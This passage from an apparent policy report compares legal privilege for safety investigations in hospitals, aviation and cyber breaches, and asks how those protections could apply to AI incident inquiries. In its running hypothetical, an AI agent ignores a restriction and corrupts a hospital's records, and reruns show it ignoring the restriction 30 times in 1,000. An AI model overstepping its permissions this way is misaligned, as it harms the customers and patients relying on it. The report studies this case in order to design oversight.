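Too few justices had joined Scott's opinion for it to bind later courts. In *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), the whole court accepted a compromise set out by Justice Keller. If a hospital proves that it has met the state's reporting requirements, the judge has no reason to look inside the protected system. Otherwise, the judge reads the files privately and releases what a required report would usually contain.

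Keller also quoted federal guidance, issued that May, on how some providers had been abusing the Act. They kept legally required records only in the protected system and refused to produce them, or they made a required record outside the system, put a copy inside, destroyed the original and claimed the copy was privileged. HHS said both practices were unlawful. AI developers could do the same with transcripts unless a statute forbade it.

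The same kind of document can be secret in one state and available in another. Scott contrasted Goff's case with one from Illinois, where a regulator had asked the pharmacy chain Walgreens for its reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. The Illinois court held the reports privileged. Walgreens had sent them to a safety organisation and kept no other reports of such errors, and state law did not require pharmacies to file them. Each new reporting duty therefore narrows the privilege. An AI law that combined compulsory incident reports with a privilege for analysis would need to list the facts that the compulsory report must include.

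Kentucky's highest court returned to the question in December 2025, in a case about a patient who fell in hospital. The hospital had an 8-page incident report and a 40-page analysis of the fall's root causes, according to the law firm Stites & Harbison (2026). Mealey's (2026) reported in *Ky. High Court* that the court held the federal privilege covered the analysis, including its factual passages. The court did not extend the privilege to incident reports that the law requires, according to Casemine's *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. d/b/a Baptist Health Paducah v. Kitchen & Jones*. The patient therefore could not get the facts the hospital's reviewers had assembled and had to look for them in other records, whereas claimants after a plane crash are denied only the NTSB's conclusions.

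Kentucky's legislature has gone further than Congress in protecting medical peer review. DBL Law's *KY Supreme Court Expands Medical Peer Review Privilege* describes a decision in which the court applied the amended state privilege to a root-cause analysis and interpreted the state law as broader than the federal one.

### Florida's right to see the records

In 2004, Florida voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gives patients access to records that hospitals and doctors make or receive in the course of business about "any adverse medical incident". The definition covers acts and omissions that caused or could have caused injury, so it includes near misses. It also covers incidents examined by peer-review or risk-management committees, whose records peer-review laws elsewhere keep from claimants.

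Amendment 7 conflicted with the 2005 Act when the family of Marie Charles sued Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida. They alleged that the hospital had injured her and left her needing round-the-clock care, according to WFSU's archive of the Florida Supreme Court's hearings (2016). The hospital produced some records but withheld others, mostly "occurrence reports". It had sent these to its patient safety organisation, as Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents* explains, and said the federal privilege covered them.

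The Florida Supreme Court ruled five to two for the family in January 2017. It held that a hospital could not avoid Amendment 7 through its own "unilateral decision" about where to put a document, according to Justia's summary of *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017). WUSF (2017) reported that the two dissenters thought the court should not have decided the case, because the family and the hospital had already settled.

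In its petition to the US Supreme Court, Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) objected that the ruling let state law override Congress's definition of work product. The objection has some weight, because if a state can remove the federal privilege from a document by requiring hospitals to keep it, a state could eliminate the privilege by requiring them to keep everything. But if hospitals can choose which documents are privileged, they could take away the patient's right. According to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*, the Court declined to hear the case that October, leaving the conflict unresolved for other states.

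The question was also reopened in Florida when a state appeal court ruled in *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles* (2022) that an employee's safety report was privileged and that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. The court asked the Florida Supreme Court to consider the question. AI developers would face the same uncertainty if Congress created a privilege without specifying which state disclosure laws it displaced.

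### England's outside investigators

American hospitals decide for themselves what to analyse and whether to share it. England also has a public body that can start its own inquiries, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). It grew out of a branch of the National Health Service (NHS) created in 2017 on the model of transport accident investigators, and became a separate statutory body in 2023. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents and other evidence, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* fact sheet (2026). They do not assign blame and cannot penalise a hospital.

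The law bars unauthorised disclosure of what people tell England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). HSSIB publishes its findings and recommendations but keeps the underlying interviews and notes confidential, in what officials call a "safe space". Anyone who wants this material for a court case can apply to the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the harm that disclosure could do to future investigations and patient safety. English air-accident records have a similar safeguard.

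The government nearly weakened this arrangement in 2026. A review by Penny Dash had recommended reducing duplication by moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and prosecutes healthcare providers. The Health Bill published in May would have abolished HSSIB and put its investigators behind an "internal wall" at the CQC, according to the Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that patient safety managers doubted staff would trust this separation.

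The CQC itself worried that its enforcement staff might one day ask the High Court for confidential material while its investigators opposed the request, as Patient Safety Learning reported. It also told Parliament that its investigators might learn of "a potential risk to patient safety on which we cannot take action," according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. The government dropped the merger in October, and on the 22nd the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status.

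The CQC's objections would also apply to placing AI investigators inside an AI regulator, which governments may be tempted to do to save money. An engineer being interviewed has to trust that the regulator's enforcement staff will never see the notes, and the High Court safeguard works best when the body defending the notes has no interest in releasing them.

### How far the medical model fits AI

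Even when an official report is inadmissible, a company can be worse off for studying a danger itself. A privilege for safety reviews would remove that disincentive. In the example of the AI agent that corrupted a hospital's records, the engineer's memo raised the developer's expected bill from $12 million to $18 million if the company kept quiet, and to $24 million if it disclosed the memo. If the engineer had written the same analysis inside a protected system like the one in the 2005 Act, claimants could not have obtained it, and the expected bill would have stayed at $12 million even after the developer shared the analysis with a safety organisation.

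The claimants would receive $6 million less on average than if the engineer had written an ordinary memo and the developer had said nothing about it. The developer would also have an incentive to move all its safety discussions into the protected system, so that embarrassing ordinary memos became rare.

The privilege also would not give the developer a reason to hold a review, as Arlen and Kraakman pointed out about privileges generally. The doctors in *Bredice* met because their hospital's accreditation depended on it. AI developers have no accreditor with that kind of influence, so lawmakers would have to require the reviews as well as protect them.

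It also matters who does the reviewing. Clinicians hold individual licences and owe duties to patients that an employer cannot waive. A surgeon who reviews a colleague's operation may also learn something to use in their own next operation. Employees of an AI company would be reviewing a product sold by a company they often own shares in, and they have no licence to lose if they review it too leniently. The contrast is not perfect, because the hospital's risk-management department ran the protected system in the Goff case, and such departments also assess legal liability. But even when a hospital's review is dishonest, there is other evidence that the hospital does not fully control.

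The most important part of that evidence is the patient's chart. Clinicians write it while treating the patient, the law requires the hospital to keep it, and the patient can ask for a copy. An independent doctor can often use it to form an opinion about what went wrong without seeing the hospital's analysis. A customer whose files an AI agent has destroyed may have no equivalent, because any transcript stays with the developer. Excluding "original records" from a privilege would not help that customer if the developer had never made them or could lawfully delete them.

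Lawmakers who wanted to copy the 2005 Act would therefore first have to create an AI equivalent of the medical chart. It could consist of the transcript, the model version, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the approvals behind its release. The developer would have to keep these records for a fixed period and give the customer a copy after an incident, with a court protecting trade secrets if necessary. The privilege would cover only work the developer produced afterwards while trying to explain the incident.

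Even then, tests would be hard to classify. A developer investigating the corrupted records might rerun the agent a thousand times and find that it ignored the restriction 30 times. That result is a fact about the product, but it did not exist before the review, and the Kentucky court's approach to root-cause analyses would probably keep it from claimants. A medical expert can work around such a gap by reading the chart, but an AI expert would have to repeat the test on the same model. A statute should therefore either leave test results outside the privilege or give claimants' experts supervised access to the model.

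A hospital's analysis of a past overdose may help prevent the next one, but an analysis of an AI agent may describe a fault that thousands of customers are still exposed to. Keeping such a fault confidential is dangerous. A version of confidential review for AI would have to require the developer to tell customers about the fault and how to contain it, even if the engineers' debate about its cause stayed private.

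Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects hospitals. The safety organisation in the Goff case served an alliance of 116 academic medical centres and 260 affiliated hospitals, so a report about an unnamed hospital could have come from any of several hundred. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and readers could often guess from the product or the date which one was responsible. An AI safety organisation could publish general patterns, but it could not promise developers the anonymity that hospitals get.

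The 2005 Act defines a provider mainly as a person or organisation with state authority to deliver healthcare, which includes the hospital whose records the agent corrupted but not the agent's developer. The hospital could analyse its own part in the failure, such as giving the agent too much access, and send the analysis to its patient safety organisation under federal privilege. If patients sued both, the hospital could withhold its analysis, but the developer would have to hand over its own. The Act lets HHS add other kinds of provider by regulation, so the department might try to include makers of medical AI. It could not easily extend a patient safety law to an agent that deletes a law firm's files.

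## Whether legal protection makes people more candid

Judges deciding whether to protect safety reports have often had to guess how people would react. Judge Corcoran thought hospital reviews would stop if claimants could read the minutes, while Mr Justice Leggatt doubted that admitting accident reports as evidence would silence witnesses. Some evidence exists, mostly from air traffic control and hospitals, but very little of it isolates the effect of legal protection.

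People who cite this evidence often confuse four results: more reports, more informative reports, safety changes and fewer accidents. Reports are the easiest to count, but staff can send more of them by reporting trivial events, so the content of reports is better evidence of candour than their number. A frank report can help prevent accidents only if somebody acts on it, and even then the action may not prevent any.

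### Denmark's jump in reports

The best-known success comes from Denmark. Air traffic controllers there used to risk a fine or a suspended licence if they reported letting two aircraft get too close. In 2000 the chair of their association said on prime-time television that controllers were not reporting such incidents because they feared punishment. In May 2001 parliament unanimously passed a law that required controllers, pilots and some others in aviation to report a long list of events or risk a fine. In return, the authorities had to keep the reports confidential and could not use them to punish anyone who reported within 72 hours. The immunity did not cover accidents, gross negligence or substance abuse.

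Naviair, which employs Denmark's controllers, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours under the new rules and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation there, described the results in a paper for Hayhurst and Holloway's *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (2003). He warned against comparing the yearly totals directly, because controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum. The new rules added many other events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. GAIN later repeated the yearly totals in its guide to just culture.

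Reports of lost separation alone rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, roughly a threefold increase, while the headline totals suggest a 65-fold one. The smaller increase still probably means that controllers became more willing to report their own mistakes, because the authorities had punished them for these events. But Nørbjerg gives no independent count of how often aircraft came too close, so the share that controllers reported is unknown before and after the law.

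Denmark's aviation authority said in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that it received 3,617 reports from the whole industry in 2002. About 24 per cent of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, which is broadly consistent with Naviair's total. Reports about flight operations, which pilots had previously filed without protection from prosecution or the press, rose by more than 75 per cent.

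There is also some evidence that the reports led to safety changes. In October 2001 a Scandinavian Airlines jet taking off from Milan hit a small business jet that had entered the runway without clearance. Naviair checked its new reports and found 40 cases of aircraft or vehicles wrongly entering Danish runways. It set up a task force, which found ambiguous signs, poor lighting and risky procedures at Danish airports, and the faults were corrected as far as possible. The Milan disaster might have prompted a review anyway, but Nørbjerg thought the task force could not have worked effectively without the reports.

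Nobody has shown that the law reduced accidents. Serious crashes are too rare in a country of Denmark's size for two years of data to reveal an effect. Nørbjerg also had an interest in the system's success, since he ran Naviair's part of it and had helped campaign for the law as deputy chair of the controllers' association.

### Immunity, secrecy, convenience or duty?

Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality on the same day. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held briefings, and increased its investigation staff from two to six so that they could reply to everyone who filed a report. The Danish figures therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, although other systems offer some clues.

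Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic as Denmark, and its controllers filed about 1,000 reports a year without legal protection. Prosecutors could use the reports, and journalists could obtain them. In 2000 a television network broadcast a recording of a misunderstanding between a pilot and controllers, which caused an uproar among controllers, but according to Nørbjerg the reporting system survived fairly well. It had been running for more than 15 years, and controllers apparently trusted the people in charge. So a system can attract many reports without immunity. It is less clear whether Swedish controllers were equally frank about serious mistakes, because only a small proportion of their reports concerned critical incidents.

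The number of reports sent to NASA's confidential system for American aviation also seems to depend on more than legal protection. The system received roughly 5,000 reports a year in the early 1980s and around 100,000 a year before the pandemic, yet the FAA's promise of leniency has changed little since 1979. Over that time, air traffic grew, NASA began accepting reports online, and airlines' joint programmes with the FAA started forwarding their reports to it. NASA warns that its totals do not measure how often safety problems occur.

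Confidentiality may have more effect on what people write. A paper by M. J. O'Leary in the same proceedings describes two reporting schemes that British Airways ran side by side. The main one recorded crew members' names. Crews readily used it to report technical faults and problems in their surroundings, but they were less open about their own performance. The other scheme was voluntary and confidential, asked about human performance, and recorded no names. O'Leary argued that the airline learned more by analysing the two together than separately. The schemes also asked different questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of confidentiality.

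A legal duty to report achieves little if nobody enforces it. American hospitals must report certain kinds of harm to federal or state authorities, but *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that they had made only 5 of 15 required reports. The sample is tiny, but HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 study that found a similar problem in nursing homes, which had failed to report 43 per cent of the falls that seriously injured residents and put them in hospital.

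Denmark's reporting duty probably worked better because it came with immunity and because other people could often see the same event. A controller who makes a mistake gets immunity only by reporting it, so staying silent is riskier than reporting whenever a pilot might report the mistake. An AI developer is often the only witness, so it seldom faces this pressure.

### Comparing the American states

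If peer-review privilege makes doctors more candid about their colleagues' mistakes, hospitals in states with stronger protection might be expected to discipline more of the doctors who endanger patients. In *State Medical Peer Review: High Cost But No Benefit*, Scheutzow (1999) compared states' laws with the number of disciplinary actions that their hospitals reported to a national database, and found no benefit from stronger protection.

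The comparison has several weaknesses. States differ in many ways besides their privilege laws, and some may have strengthened protection because reviews were working badly. Discipline is also a poor measure of candour, since a frank discussion of an error may lead to better training rather than disciplinary action.

The database is also unreliable. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a 1996 conference that concluded that hospitals filed unreasonably few reports if peer review was working properly. Hospitals may have disciplined doctors without reporting it, or found ways to avoid formal discipline. Scheutzow's result is therefore a reason to doubt that privilege greatly increases formal discipline, but it is weak evidence about how openly doctors talk in peer review meetings.

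Florida's Amendment 7, which gave patients access to hospitals' incident records in 2004, could have provided a better test. Researchers could have compared staff reports there before and after the change with reports in a state that kept its protection, but no such study appears to exist. The closest evidence is one patient safety organisation's remark to inspectors, reported in HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), that some Florida hospitals were not reporting safety information because they were unsure whether the law protected it.

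### The harm that hospitals never recorded

The Danish figures don't include the number of events that controllers could have reported. In the inspector general's hospital studies, reviewers got a comparable count by first identifying harm from patients' medical records, and then asked whether the hospitals knew about it.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined harm to Medicare patients (mostly people aged 65 or over) who had left hospital in October 2008. All 189 hospitals surveyed had incident reporting systems, but staff had reported only an estimated 14 per cent of the harm. Administrators said staff had not thought most of the unreported events were reportable. Another quarter of all the events were of a kind staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events in the sample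 and changed their policies after five.

The inspector general studied the subject again in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, which looked at patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board (2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. They had not captured 49 per cent of them, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 per cent. The hospitals answered in 2023, five years after the events, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

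Hospitals' explanations for missing harm events again had little to do with fear of lawsuits. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff regarded 46 per cent of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm. Another 20 per cent were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and 16 per cent did not meet the hospital's criteria for reporting. Hospitals said that only 8 per cent were events staff should have captured.

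These answers suggest that clearer definitions might increase reporting more than stronger privilege would. The answers are not conclusive, because a hospital is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that its staff hid something to avoid a lawsuit. Fear of litigation can also influence how a hospital defines harm. But a nurse who sincerely regards a bad reaction as a normal side effect will not report it, whatever the confidentiality rules are.

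Patient safety organisations were only starting work in 2008, and by 2018 more than half of hospitals had joined one. Over the same period, the share of harm that hospitals captured rose from 14 per cent to at least 35 per cent. But the first study counted only incident reports, while the second also counted other ways of detecting harm, so comparing them is not a clean before-and-after test of the federal patient safety law.

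According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54 per cent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 per cent). Neither method relies on a clinician admitting a mistake, so the apparent improvement may have nothing to do with candour.

Harm did not become much rarer either. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27 per cent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and about a quarter did in October 2018. The rate might have been higher without the new law, but these figures don't show a large benefit.

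### What hospitals think of the protected programme

For the 2019 study, HHS OIG asked a random sample of 600 general hospitals about patient safety organisations and received 474 replies. It estimated that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with one. Among these, 83 per cent said the legal protection had been very important in their decision to join, and 80 per cent said the organisation's feedback had helped to prevent future harm.

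Those answers are encouraging, but they come from hospitals that had chosen to take part, and the inspectors did not verify them. In one example, an organisation had warned its members about a faulty medical device. Another organisation said hospitals hesitated to send it reports of harm but "will talk in a protected environment". It therefore held confidential meetings where members discussed their cases, and its membership quadrupled. This is some of the better evidence that protection makes people willing to share more, although it is one organisation's account of its own success.

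Hospitals were less confident about the strength of the protection. Among participating hospitals, 57 per cent had trouble working out which information the privilege covered. Uncertainty about the protection influenced nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that stayed out, but almost all of them also thought the programme duplicated other safety work. They might not have joined even if the privilege had been clear.

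Six years later, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme's promise "remains unfulfilled". Some hospitals still feared that courts would not uphold the privilege, or that the health department would punish them for what they shared. The inspectors relied mainly on interviews, including with five patient safety organisations and four hospitals, so their findings do not show how common these fears are. They also noted that there was little research on whether the programme as a whole had made patients safer. The poor results may mean that privilege does little to make people more candid, or only that hospitals do not trust this particular privilege.

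### Openness without higher costs in Michigan

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when its own review found that the care had been at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares liability claims against the health system before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

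New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The health system's average monthly liability costs fell by more than half.

A fall in claims could offset the expense of disclosure for an AI company. In the hospital example, disclosing the memo raised the developer's expected bill from $18 million to $24 million, assuming the claims stayed at $40 million. If openness and an early offer reduced the claims by 25 per cent, to $30 million, the developer would expect to pay 0.6 × $30 million, or $18 million, the same as if it had not disclosed the memo. For comparison, Michigan's rate of new claims fell by 36 per cent.

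But the study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during its later years. In a 2018 study, Kachalia and colleagues addressed this weakness by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. The rate of new claims and the cost of defending them improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any. Together the studies are reasonable evidence that a hospital can tell patients about its errors without paying more, but weaker evidence that doing so saves money.

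Neither study tested whether openness could replace legal protection. Michigan's peer-review law still kept the doctors' internal discussions out of court while the health system told patients what it had concluded. The studies also measured claims and costs, so they do not show whether staff reported more errors or whether patients suffered fewer errors.

### From controllers to companies

Most of this evidence concerns individuals whose main worries can be removed by the government or an employer. Danish air traffic controllers feared a fine or the loss of their licence, and parliament could promise that reporting would lead to neither. An AI company given a similar promise could still be sued for damages.

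A controller who knows about a mistake can also report it personally. At an AI company, an engineer may be frank with a manager who then decides not to tell anyone outside the company. Reports from American hospitals can also stop with an intermediary. In 2022, only 3 of the 44 patient safety organisations that reported working with hospitals sent data to the national network. The network received about 200,000 reports that year, while a single organisation told HHS OIG that it collects 500,000 a year. Clinicians had evidently written many reports that never reached the network. Mistrust was part of the reason, but the organisations also found the required data format burdensome and saw little benefit in contributing.

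Michigan's health system is a closer parallel to an AI developer, since it employed its doctors and paid claims through its own insurance company. But admitting a surgeon's error to one patient seldom gave other patients grounds to sue. A developer that admits a fault in a widely used model may give thousands of customers evidence for their own claims. It would find the cost of settling early much harder to estimate, and it could not count on claims falling as they did at Michigan.

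Governments could gather better evidence on AI companies than Denmark did on its air traffic controllers. If they required incident reports for a year before adding legal protection, they could see what the protection changed. They could also check the reports against incidents that customers or outside testers had found independently. So few companies build the most advanced models that the results would be more like case studies than a statistical test, but they would at least show which known incidents a company had left out.

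## Company investigations run through lawyers

The special protections for accident reports and hospital reviews mostly do not apply to AI developers. A developer that wants to investigate its own failure confidentially has to rely on the rules that protect anyone expecting a lawsuit. It hires an outside law firm, the law firm hires the technical investigators, and the company later tells the court that the investigators' work was part of its legal defence.

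Hacked companies have run their investigations through lawyers for years. They are the closest precedent for AI because the evidence is on the company's own computers, and the customers who might sue need an expert to understand it.

### What the two protections cover

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It can also cover communications with an expert who helps the lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains the client's books. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, or communications with an expert whose own advice the client wants.

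Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. Courts commonly deny the protection if the company would have produced much the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit. Claimants can overcome it by showing that they have a substantial need for the document and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. They can rarely show this after a hack, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), because they can usually get the computer logs and have their own expert analyse them. Claimants in an AI case would have a better argument if the developer had since withdrawn the model that its investigators tested.

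Neither protection usually covers work done before the accident. After hackers broke into the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, the company tried to withhold security audits from 2013 and 2014. The court called them normal business functions, even though lawyers had supervised them. A court would probably treat an AI developer's routine safety tests the same way.

A company can also lose privilege by showing legal advice to an outsider. Work-product protection usually survives unless the company shows the document to an opponent. Courts disagree about whether giving either kind of document to a regulator lets private claimants obtain it too. A company that wants to help a safety investigator therefore has to consider whether the people suing it might get the same documents.

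### Three reports that courts released

In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that a hacker had stolen data on about 100 million customers. It hired a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant had had a contract with the bank since 2015 to respond to this kind of incident.

In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a federal judge in Virginia accepted that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant started work, but still ordered the bank to give claimants Mandiant's report. Mandiant's new agreement covered the same services as the old one, and the bank couldn't show that Mandiant would have written anything different without the lawyers. Capital One had also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested it needed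 the report for its business.

The bank objected that the ruling would encourage companies to stop keeping investigators on contract, or to hire unfamiliar ones after every breach. The judge replied that companies could protect their lawyers' work by using different vendors, contracts or teams.

Hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill in 2017, and a former client, Guo Wengui, sued after his confidential information became public. Clark Hill said its usual security contractor had investigated to keep the business running, while the consultants Duff & Phelps had investigated separately for its lawyers. The retailer Target had won with that argument in 2015. But Clark Hill had also refused to tell Guo why it thought the attack had happened, saying that everything it understood came from its lawyers and their consultants.

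In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg concluded that Duff & Phelps had apparently done the only full investigation. Its report contained pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. The judge thought Clark Hill had wanted cybersecurity advice rather than legal advice.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, hired lawyers on the day in May 2019 when its software flagged a possible break-in, and the lawyers engaged the investigators Kroll a day later. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the company's claims to both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. The court found that Rutter's had not anticipated litigation when it engaged Kroll (Morrison Foerster, 2021). Kroll's contract suggested that nobody yet knew whether there had been a breach.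 On this reasoning, a company that investigates at the first warning is less likely to keep the results confidential than one that waits until it expects to be sued.

Some companies do succeed in protecting their reports. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* points to a more flexible line of cases, including a 2017 ruling that protected a Mandiant report for the credit bureau Experian. Experian won partly because it had not given the full report to its own incident-response team. But only a handful of hacked companies had won work-product protection when McGuireWoods (2021) reviewed the Rutter's ruling. Under these rulings, a company is more likely to win protection if it keeps the findings from the people who have to repair its systems.

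### Reports that nobody writes

To find out how lawyers had responded, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They took notes because early participants were uncomfortable with recordings, and later asked everyone to check a summary of the findings. The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. But many of the lawyers were describing their own conduct and had little reason to invent habits that made them look secretive.

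None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One said that about 75 per cent of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most 25 per cent did now. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "in such a report we would have to document all the ...". Lawyers were more willing to request one when the client's security had been good, so the failures that others could learn most from were the least likely to be written up.

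Several lawyers also avoided putting recommendations in writing. One worried that investigators might propose nine improvements, the client might make three, and a hacker might later get in through a gap that one of the other six would have closed. After the Clark Hill ruling, a post on LexBlog likewise advised companies to leave repairs out of the report they commissioned for their lawyers, and warned that sharing it with the police could forfeit privilege.

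Lawyers told the researchers that they could pass on recommendations by word of mouth, but investigators were less confident. One said he would not read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block or allow. Others said that spoken recommendations left IT staff without a document they could have used to persuade managers to pay for better security. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with the results of a thousand test runs, which no engineer could remember accurately.

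Working through lawyers also hampers the investigation itself. Lawyers often preferred investigators who had never worked for the client and so had to learn its network during the attack. Many lawyers limited important discussions to a few decision-makers, so the employees who knew the systems best might answer a question and then have to leave the call. One investigator said that evidence could disappear while he waited for lawyers to pass on his requests.

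People outside the company got even less. Insurers almost never received written findings, and one broker said lawyers would show insurers slides but not let them take photographs. Regulators' success in getting information depended partly on their power. Many lawyers thought it was not worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but a state insurance regulator could usually get answers from insurers because it could revoke their licences.

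Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers exaggerate the danger, since few hacks lead to lawsuits and even fewer lead to discovery. They also suggest that some law firms benefit from the emphasis on privilege because it keeps them in charge of the response. They would replace the current arrangement with a privilege that covers a company's response to a cyber incident, whether or not a lawyer was involved. The company could share its analysis with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. In return, it would have to disclose a standard set of facts about the incident, and perhaps let an independent provider collect the logs and other evidence for claimants.

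This would remove most of the reasons for avoiding written reports, but the privilege would still not require the company to show its analysis to anyone. Outsiders would depend heavily on the compulsory disclosures, and a company can leave the most important fact out of them.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She was badly injured.

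Cruise staff met state and federal regulators the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody described it at those meetings. The staff had planned to show it in a video without describing it, and a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

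Much of this is public because Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and released the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. They criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The release also included an engineering firm's analysis of why the car had moved. An investigation run by lawyers can therefore produce a frank public account, but Cruise had lost its permits and needed to regain regulators' trust. A company under less pressure can decide not to publish its lawyers' findings, so the reports that companies release are not a fair sample of those they commission.

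Quinn Emanuel also concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, and readers of the firm's report could not have known how prosecutors would see the same events.

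Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to the federal car-safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The total of about $2.1 million was much less than the $6 million that disclosing one memo cost the developer in the hospital example. The suspension of its permits did Cruise far more damage, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in California. Most AI developers do not need a permit to release a model, so regulators could not impose an equivalent penalty on them.

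### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has also tried an official alternative to inquiries run by companies' lawyers. In 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the NTSB. Its members came from government agencies and technology companies and kept their existing jobs. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

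The board's review of Microsoft showed that this could work. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email accounts, including that of the US commerce secretary. Microsoft cooperated with the review, and the board's report, published in April 2024, still called the company's security culture "inadequate" and the intrusion preventable. Microsoft was more candid with the board than with the public. In November 2023 it told the board that its published explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

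Microsoft may have been unusually willing to help, because the federal government is one of its largest customers and several agencies had seats on the board. A company that sold nothing to the government would have had less to lose by refusing. Even with Microsoft's cooperation, the board never established how the hackers had obtained the key, because records were missing and Microsoft did not know.

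The board's design had drawn criticism before that report appeared. At a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the security executive Tarah Wheeler compared it to an NTSB run by the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive. She wanted full-time investigators. Wheeler, who had responded to security incidents herself, said a lawyer once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop data from leaking. She believed the real answers were often about three layers deeper than the information the board was receiving.

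Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, agreed that the board needed some full-time members. But he argued that a board with no potential conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it was investigating. He preferred replacing conflicted members case by case with people of similar expertise.

The witnesses also questioned how the board chose its cases. Its second review had examined the hacker group Lapsus$. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, said the report had strayed into other groups and repeated familiar advice. Herr thought the board should investigate specific failures, because other bodies could study trends. Miller and Herr both wanted public criteria for selecting cases. Such criteria would make it harder for a company to claim that a board had singled it out, or for a board to avoid an awkward case.

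In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Because the board rested on an executive order, the administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress. The 2026 bills would give an AI investigation board a firmer basis in statute. Companies need that assurance because they may face lawsuits about evidence several years after handing it over.

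### Protection in return for evidence

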